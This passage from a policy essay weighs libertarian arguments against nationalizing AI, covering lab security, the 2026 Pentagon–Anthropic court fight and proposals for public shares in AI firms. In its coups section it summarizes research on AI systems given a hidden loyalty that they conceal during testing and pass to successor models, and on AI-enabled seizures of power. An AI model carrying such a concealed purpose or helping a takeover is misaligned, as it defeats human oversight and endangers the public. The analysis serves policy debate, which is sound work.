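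The state's power to punish doesn't depend on ownership either. Aschenbrenner stresses that a government can threaten leakers with prison. A 1996 law already allows this when the secrets belong to a private company, with up to 15 years in prison for anyone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Classified work comes with broader rules and often heavier penalties, but these also apply to private contractors doing classified work.

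### Five laboratories or one

Critics of nationalization say that having several companies gives a country more chances to make a discovery. Having several companies also gives spies more targets. An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine.

Suppose that five independent laboratories each have a 30 percent chance of making a decisive breakthrough and a 20 percent chance of losing their secrets to a thief. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. The chance that all five escape theft is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent, so the chance that at least one loses its secrets is 67 percent. A single project with the same odds as one laboratory would have a 30 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of theft.

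Theft matters most when the thief robs a laboratory that has the breakthrough. If success and theft are independent, each laboratory has a 6 percent chance of this, and the chance that it happens to at least one of the five is 27 percent. There is a further 57 percent chance that at least one laboratory succeeds and the breakthrough stays secret. The single project has a 6 percent chance of a stolen breakthrough and a 24 percent chance of one that stays secret.

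Compared with the single project, the five laboratories more than double the chance of an exclusive breakthrough, adding about 33 percentage points, but more than quadruple the chance that a rival steals one, adding about 21. On these numbers, the single project is better only if a stolen breakthrough would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an exclusive one would do good.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. All of the figures below are rounded percentages.

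| Arrangement | Somebody succeeds | The breakthrough stays secret | A rival steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent laboratories | 83 | 57 | 27 |
| Five laboratories using the same method | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| One project with the odds of one laboratory | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| One project with pooled chips and a 60 percent chance of success | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| The same project as a bigger target, with a 40 percent risk of theft | 60 | 36 | 24 |
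| One project with five independent teams and a 20 percent risk of theft | 83 | 67 | 17 |
| Five independent laboratories with a 4 percent risk of theft each | 83 | 77 | 6 |

The critics' case depends heavily on the laboratories being different. If all five use the same method, they succeed or fail together, and the extra four only give thieves more chances to steal. A shared method is plausible, since Chessen and Martell complain that private investment is concentrated on one kind of AI and want the government to pay for alternatives. Real companies probably fall between the first two rows of the table.

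By pooling their resources, the merged laboratories could train a larger model than any of them could afford alone. But with a 20 percent risk of theft, the single project would need about a 71 percent chance of success to match the five independent laboratories' chance of an exclusive breakthrough.

A merged project might also attract more thieves. Forethought argues that a merger would give spies fewer systems to attack and defenders more money, but would also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The project might even offer more ways in if it employed more people and used more buildings than the separate companies had. Forethought can't say which effect would be larger, and nobody else has the data to settle it.

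In the sixth row, one project with five truly independent teams does better on both counts than five separate laboratories. This result should trouble the critics most. Such a project is plausible, since the Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once.

A follower of Hayek would reply that teams with one budget and one director don't stay independent for long. Sooner or later the director will end the approach he believes in least, and nobody outside the project can continue it. The Manhattan Project had to keep its rival methods going for only about three years. The critics need this reply because without it, their argument for parallel research would equally support a single project with several teams.

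The last row is the best answer to the theft premise. If better security cut each laboratory's risk from 20 to 4 percent, five laboratories would be no more likely to lose a breakthrough than the single unprotected project, and almost three times as likely to make one. A merged project could also have better security. With the same 4 percent risk, the project with five teams would lose a breakthrough about 3 percent of the time, against 6 percent for the separate laboratories. But that difference is only about 3 points, compared with 10 when security was poor, so a merger adds less protection when security is already good.

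Security may protect an exclusive breakthrough for a few years, but it can't protect it for much longer if the rival's own researchers are good. The essay *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* observes that after World War II many countries could build a bomb, or come close, for far less than the first one had cost.

### Protection without a merger

State-grade protection could probably address most of the concern about theft without merging the laboratories. None of the measures RAND lists depends on who owns the laboratory or on there being only one. Forethought, which says it is not expert in this area, sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects. Even the Harrises, who take the threat very seriously, say that many of their recommendations do not require a national project. They want the NSA to work with every leading laboratory, the government to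 warn companies about specific threats, and former special forces operators to test the design of new data centers.

Better security takes time and money, and a company that spent two years on it while its competitors raced ahead might lose more by falling behind than it gained by protecting its secrets. The government would have to pay for part of the work or impose the same standard on all the leading laboratories. Either would go beyond what many libertarians want, but protecting a country from foreign spies falls within even Nozick's minimal state.

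The critics would also have to accept strict security inside the laboratories. The Harrises want intensive background checks, including questions about relatives and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They propose an executive order that would let companies hire and fire based on these checks. One researcher told them that well over half of his colleagues at leading laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese citizens. Strict vetting could therefore exclude some of the best people, and the Harrises admit that America could lose its lead through security measures that slow research as surely as through theft.

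Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add further restrictions to protect ideas. At SL4 an employer would review what staff publish and post on social media, require them to report relationships, and restrict their foreign travel. At SL5 staff would need government clearance or an equivalent, could not work from home, and might live on site. The RAND team sets out what each level of protection would require, without recommending these measures for everyone, and leaves companies to judge whether their secrets justify them.

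A libertarian might reasonably accept SL3 for all the leading laboratories and reserve the higher levels for systems that tests show to be dangerous. But if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, the most important laboratories would end up at SL5, with intelligence officers in the building and the government deciding who could work there. The companies would still choose their own research and compete with one another, so this would not amount to nationalization. But RAND designed its levels to keep out foreign governments, and they would do little to protect a company from its own government. The officers who guarded the weights would be well placed to copy them.

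High security would also weaken one of the main arguments for competition. A researcher who thinks her employer is on the wrong path can now resign, join a rival or start a company, and take much of what she knows with her. If her knowledge were classified and the government controlled her clearance, she might need its permission to work at another laboratory.

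## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the fear of state power, early 2026

In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and sued when the government punished it. The dispute gave libertarians, who had long warned that governments would use AI for surveillance and coercion, an actual case to argue about.

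The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused to allow

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human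 decision.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and collect public posts, and AI could combine them into a file on nearly everybody. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

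Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

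The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label over the Defense Production Act and announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

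Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California it challenged the public orders and the designation made under a 2010 law. In Washington it challenged a parallel designation made under a 2018 law (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

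Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, and in August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon's only remaining argument was its distrust of the company, which Michael had attributed largely to Anthropic's behavior in the press.

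The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under the 2018 law.

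Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report, quotes the passage.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, while the rest of the federal government can still use Anthropic's products. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would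 probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The request was still pending in late November.

### Who should set military policy

The Pentagon's argument is better than the insults in Hegseth's and Trump's posts. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the country fights. Michael complained on CNBC that the Pentagon depended on one supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation."

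He had some grounds for concern. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing suggests that the refusals were deliberate, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a commander in battle can't wait for a supplier to correct a refusal.

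Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

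Libertarians who accept Nozick's minimal state can't easily dismiss this. If every supplier could veto particular uses of its product, the armed forces would answer to the suppliers as well as to the voters.

However, the argument justifies only a decision to buy elsewhere. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic even on civilian work would not have made any military operation safer. The two threats are also hard to reconcile. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, as Michael complained, but a government that really suspected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying its army. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

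### How the critics read it

Tyler Cowen worried more about the government than about the companies. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*, he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself." He gave the Vietnam War as an example, and he thinks the United States could behave worse abroad if other countries are less able to constrain it.

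Cowen recommends fast private development of AI and careful military purchasing, along with some of the suspicion of the American government found among libertarian opponents of war and the New Left of the 1960s. He admits that these ideas are not entirely consistent. His worry also applies without nationalization, because a government that buys the best model from a willing company is as dangerous to other countries as one that builds it, so private ownership reduces the risk he describes only if companies sometimes refuse to sell.

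In May, *Reason* published *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, which says Anthropic was right to warn about surveillance and killing but opposes both regulation and government control of AI. It points out that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. That contract allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore loosen part of the restriction by changing its policy.

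*Reason* would rather build respect for liberty into the models, so that they refuse to violate people's rights whoever gives the order. It compares this to encryption, which protects a message even from the company that carries it. The comparison is loose, because a government that has a model's weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, whereas strong encryption holds against anyone who lacks the key. The remedy has also become legally risky since the article appeared, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted the restrictions Anthropic encodes in Claude as evidence in the Pentagon's favor. A company that took the magazine's advice might therefore receive the same label.

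Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI plan while working in the White House and later joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. He told Reason that it was "completely absurd" for the government to try to destroy arguably the country's most promising AI company only eight months after publishing the plan. He also joined the Foundation for American Innovation and others in a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. The Cato Institute signed a separate brief with several free-speech groups.

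Ball saw Anthropic's early victory in California as "Randian," after the novelist Ayn Rand, whose industrialist heroes defy the state. He thought the government had learned that it couldn't treat companies like Anthropic as it pleased. The September ruling makes that conclusion look premature.

Industry leaders were talking about nationalization too, Futurism reported in March. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point." Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this was likely on the current path.

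None of these remarks shows that officials were planning a takeover. Karp was urging other companies to cooperate with the military, which is one of Palantir's main customers, and Altman had just made his own deal with the Pentagon.

### Governments need people who obey

The deepest objection to a state AI project is that it could free a government from depending on other people. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer whom libertarians still admire, argued that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands his subjects lend him, so he falls if enough of them stop obeying.

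This has sometimes happened quickly. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours.

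*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this check. The most direct way is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. A president could automate much of the army, have the machines put his commands above everything else, and justify this by the need for speed. If he later gave an unlawful order, too few soldiers would be left to refuse it. He might not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

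A leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal to himself. Someone who controls a model's training might give it a purpose that it hides during tests and acts on only after the army or the civil service has come to depend on it. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the purpose on to them.

The last danger the report describes is that a small group might have exclusive use of the best systems. Suppose a few officials had an AI better than any human team at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. They could run a huge number of copies, all working for them, before anyone outside the group knew it existed.

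A single state project would make all of this easier. Whoever directed it would control how the models were trained, where the government used them and who else had access. The government already has the police, the prosecutors and the army. The project would also remove the rival companies that Forethought counted on to expose a hidden loyalty.

The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow bear directly on this fear. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI surveillance could replace the people a police state needs to watch everyone else. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and their reports were useful only once someone had read them. A government that could have AI do this work would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

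This is still mostly a fear about future systems. No government has a robot army, and Anthropic refused partly because it judged that Claude wasn't good enough to run one. The need for human obedience is also a weaker check than the examples of Kapp and Yoon suggest, since many soldiers have fired on crowds when told to. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to use AI that obeys the law instead of a particular person. An army of machines that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect people better than human soldiers do. But in a state monopoly, the government would both decide what counts as unlawful and check that the machines would refuse.

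### Could a company seize power the same way?

The head of an AI company could use the same methods. A company head with no soldiers might sell the army a model with a hidden loyalty and wait until the army relied on it. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats company leaders as possible plotters alongside presidents and generals. Aschenbrenner also feared this, which is why he wanted superintelligence under an official chain of command.

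The D.C. Circuit judges worried about a milder version of this. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The evidence against Anthropic was thin, but the general concern is reasonable. It applies equally to OpenAI or any other supplier, so blacklisting one company does little about it. Independent testing and buying from several suppliers would do more, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend both.

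The East India Company is a precedent for a private company conquering a country. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and it went on to govern much of India. Classical liberals can reply that the company held a trading monopoly from the British government and that Adam Smith was among its fiercest critics. But private ownership did not make the conquest any less harmful to its victims.

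How dangerous each kind of plot would be depends on who could detect it, refuse to take part, and undo it.

| Who tries to seize power | Who could detect it | Who could refuse | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president with a state monopoly on AGI | Project staff, and legislators if they can get access | Soldiers, officials and engineers whom AI hasn't replaced | Courts and legislators, without comparable AI |
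| A president who buys AGI from several companies | The same people, plus researchers at the companies | The same people, plus any company that declines to sell | Courts and legislators, perhaps with help from the companies |
| The head of one of several AGI companies | Employees, rival companies and government testers | Employees, business partners and customers | Police, courts and the army |
| The head of a company far ahead of all others | Employees and government testers | Employees whom AI hasn't replaced | The government, if it acts early enough |

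Having several developers is safer in every column, whether the plotter is a president or a company head. This supports the critics' objection to a state monopoly, but it is an equally strong argument against a private one.

A president with a monopoly on AGI could seize power more easily than a company head with the same monopoly. The president already commands the army, and many of his orders would look lawful until the last moment. A company head would have to defeat or corrupt a government that could arrest him. But a president faces elections and a legislature that can cut off his funding, while the founder of a private company may answer to nobody inside it. The two could also work together, with the company providing a loyal system and the president legal cover.

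The critics therefore have to show that no company is likely to pull far ahead of its competitors. If one did, the choice would be between a private monopoly and a state monopoly. A monopoly held by a state with working courts and regular elections might be less dangerous, at least until the officials running it no longer needed anyone's consent.

### What refusal cost

Anthropic could say no because the government didn't own it, and the lawsuit that followed made public Michael's memo, his later email and the terms of the negotiations. A state laboratory director who objected to the same uses could have resigned or risked dismissal, and secrecy laws might have kept the director's reasons from the public.

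But the company's control over Claude was weak even before the dispute. Lin's order describes the limits on military use as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch the model off, so if officials had broken the agreement, the company might never have known. Its refusal also didn't leave the Pentagon without AI, because OpenAI was willing to sell on broader terms. Competition lets a company refuse, but the refusal prevents a particular use only if every other capable supplier also refuses.

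The government also did a lot of damage quickly without owning any of Anthropic's shares. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic waited 27 days for Lin's first order, and the designation at issue in Washington stayed in force throughout. A smaller company might have given in during the first week, and the public might never have heard about it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

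If the September ruling stands, refusing will become riskier. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has a business interest in making this claim, but 17 former senior security officials made a similar argument in October, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that this and future administrations could punish any company that fell out of favor. They also thought developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any it disliked.

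Libertarians who want to keep AI out of government control need to oppose more than state ownership. A government that is a large customer of a company and can frighten its other customers may get much of the obedience it would get through ownership. Limits on procurement powers and on the Defense Production Act may matter as much as private ownership.

The California case suggests that ownership would add significantly to the power the state already has. Lin could restore Anthropic's position within a month because the company still had its own managers and money, as well as other customers. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced Amodei and dropped the two restrictions without anyone else's consent, and probably nobody would have been able to sue.

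## Public shareholdings, capture and political control of research, mid-2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and the head of OpenAI each suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies. Trump and OpenAI talked about sharing the profits, and Sanders also wanted control. None of them proposed a government AGI project. Libertarians objected that a government with shares in AI companies would protect those companies from competitors and meddle in their research.

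### Half of every large AI company

AI models learn from books, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people wrote, and AI companies mostly used this material without asking or paying. In a June 2026 New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that the public should therefore share in the wealth. He also objected to a few billionaires deciding how AI will change everyone's life. On June 18 he introduced his remedy, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate.

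The bill would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would give the fund 100 million new ones for free, halving every existing shareholder's stake. If the founders held special shares with extra votes, the fund would get as many of those too.

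A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need votes from some private shareholders to pass anything. The directors it chose could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

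Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations completely. Google, for example, could presumably no longer fund AI research from its advertising profits.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said a 5 percent annual payment could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Since the bill protects the fund from having to sell shares, Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would get the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total, compared with about $630 billion paid by all S&P 500 companies in 2024.

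The bill would repeat the levy whenever a company issued more shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If a company raised $10 billion by selling new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so the fund would gain half the value of the new money at the expense of the existing private shareholders. They would lose unless the company turned the $10 billion into at least $20 billion. Companies could borrow instead, but lenders are wary of companies that lose money. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money and need enormous sums, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. This clause might therefore slow the industry more than the original levy would.

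### Five percent and a partnership

OpenAI wanted the leading developers to give up much less. Altman's plan for a 5 percent stake in each, reported in July, was modeled on Alaska's public fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued the stake in OpenAI at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 of equity per American, not an annual payment. The plan could also include Anthropic, Google and Meta, but *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) says it was unclear whether they would agree. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity.

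Trump said that public stakes in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing." TAG24, citing Semafor, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned sovereign wealth fund.

The companies had their own reasons to offer shares. Kalash thinks people who worry about jobs, surveillance and concentrated wealth no longer trust them, and that they may lose less by giving the public a small stake as political insurance than they would through harsh regulation or a forced breakup. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), the blogger Mike Masnick more bluntly describes the stake as a cut that Trump demanded in return for not attacking the companies.

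The government had ways to hurt AI companies. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic switch off access to its most advanced models, and it lifted the controls only at the end of the month. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) conclude that a "voluntary" equity deal under such conditions would not be an ordinary market transaction.

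By October Trump was still only considering such deals. Any deal might need an act of Congress, and Sanders's bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. The companies therefore remained private, and the critics were mostly arguing about what would happen if that changed.

### Thierer's four dangers

Adam Thierer gave the fullest libertarian reply in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute. He objects to small stakes as well as to outright ownership, and warns of four dangers:

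1. Officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, which would slow innovation.
2. Companies would compete for political favor instead of customers.
3. America would lose the private investment and competition that keep it ahead of other countries.
4. Officials would use their influence over AI companies to control what people can read and say.

The first danger, which comes from Hayek's argument about discovery, barely applies to a fund that never votes its shares. The third danger depends on how much of each company the government takes. A one-time transfer of 5 percent of a company would make little difference to its investors, but Sanders's bill would halve their holdings and then tax each new sale of shares.

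In *No One Can Control the Future*, Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor in chief of *Reason*, says advocates of public ownership assume they know which companies will matter. In the 2010s many people thought Facebook's dominance would last unless the government stepped in. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. She thinks that if Washington had turned Facebook into a regulated utility, it might have made that dominance permanent.

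Facebook is a weak example because many of those teenagers moved to Instagram, which the same company had bought in 2012. MySpace and Yahoo, which Huddleston and DeHaven also cite, are better examples because journalists once described them as unbeatable and they lost to outside competitors. A government that had bought shares in Yahoo in 1998 would have had a financial reason to favor it over Google.

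Mangu-Ward also rejects Sanders's moral claim. She argues that every inventor uses earlier people's work and that doing so doesn't create a debt to the state. Ben Ritz (2026) of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, agreed in a letter to The New York Times that Sanders's principle would cover almost any business, since nearly all benefit from public research or roads. This objection is strong against taking half of a company but weaker against taxing it, because governments already justify taxes partly by what they provide. If AI companies did take writers' work unfairly, the writers are the obvious people to compensate. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries.

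Huddleston and DeHaven also raise a legal objection, citing their Cato colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that the bill would violate the constitutional rule against taking private property without just compensation. Supporters could answer that Congress has broad power to tax and that the companies would issue new shares, so nobody would have to surrender existing ones. No court has ruled on a tax like this.

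### The airline regulator that Kahn closed

Thierer's evidence for the second danger, cronyism, comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote the standard work on regulation in 1971. Unlike Stigler's explanation of capture, Kahn's doesn't depend on lobbying. A commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies to deliver the service, and the public blames the commission if one of them fails. Honest officials therefore come to equate the public interest with the health of those companies, and to see a newcomer who might take their customers as a threat.

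In 1977 President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American airline routes and fares since 1938. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none. The board did not control flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as one of similar length from Boston to Washington. Kahn decided that the agency could not be reformed. He helped persuade Congress to deregulate the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

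The board owned no airlines, so its history is evidence about regulation, not ownership. It may be more useful against an AI licensing agency than against a public shareholding. But Kahn's explanation applies at least as well to an owner, since an owner wants its companies to do well even if nobody blames it when they fail. The case also counts against the idea that government powers never go away, because a Democratic president and Congress abolished the board's.

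Several critics who are not libertarians have extended the argument to ownership. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Sanders's aims but think that his fund would give companies more influence over the government. They argue that if adding another $5 trillion to the chipmaker Nvidia's value would double the public's holding, the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

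Norway is an ambiguous precedent for both sides. Its government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor directly. Its sovereign wealth fund is separate, invests only abroad, and holds at most 10 percent of any listed company. The senator wants to control important companies at home and cites the fund as a model, but its rules prevent it from doing that.

### What Washington has done with its shares

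The Trump administration's existing shareholdings provide a more direct test than airlines or Norwegian oil. These holdings differ greatly in how much power they give the government, and a larger stake does not reliably give it more.

| Holding | Share of the company | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Block anything that needs a majority and choose up to half the board |
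| OpenAI's idea | 5 percent | Unclear; very little if the shares carry no votes |
| Intel | About 10 percent | Very little by itself; it agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | Veto plant closures, a new headquarters and moving jobs abroad |

The government paid for its Intel shares in August 2025 with $8.9 billion that it had already promised the company in grants and contracts. It took no seat on the board. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the administration has often asked for shares in return for money the government had first offered without that condition.

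There is little evidence that these shares have let officials run Intel. The clearest political interference came before the government owned any of them, when Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Favoritism is harder to rule out. A few weeks after the government's deal with Intel, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company while it needed the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive said that the administration had no part in the decision, and the investment may have had good business reasons. But when the government owns shares in one company and licenses another's exports, outsiders can't easily tell whether the second invested in the first for business reasons or to win favor with the government.

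U.S. Steel is much better evidence for the critics. In 2025 the government demanded a golden share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there, but reversed the decision after the administration threatened to use the share's veto. The share had existed for about three months, and the government had paid nothing for it. Thierer warns that officials could put similar pressure on an AI company over its models' output.

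The veto didn't clearly damage U.S. Steel. The company had promised to keep paying the workers in any case, and in December 2025 it announced that it would restart a furnace at Granite City, Illinois, to meet demand. But whether or not the decision was good, a politician made it to benefit a place with many voters, and it had little to do with the security grounds for the golden share.

These two companies are among 41 in which the administration had taken or announced an ownership stake, according to a Cato Institute count in November 2026, up from just over 20 in June. Only 15 of the deals had closed, four had closed in part, and the other 22 were still announcements. Even a closed deal may have given the government only a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later.

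Cato counts each company once, even if several agencies deal with it, and includes only stakes in the company itself. It leaves out Alcoa, for instance, because the Pentagon invested in a gallium project at one of Alcoa's refineries and not in Alcoa. It also excludes investments by the US International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress authorized in 2018 to buy equity. The total is therefore a fair measure of how far the practice has spread, but it gives little information about how much control the government has or how it has used that control.

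Most of the 41 companies had already received federal contracts, grants or loans. Supporters could argue that shares give taxpayers a return on help they were providing anyway. Cato concludes instead that the government could get what it needed without becoming an owner, and prefers long-term purchase contracts. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would win a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. In 2026 a Senate defense bill proposed giving the Pentagon authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries. The committee responsible for the bill acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption."

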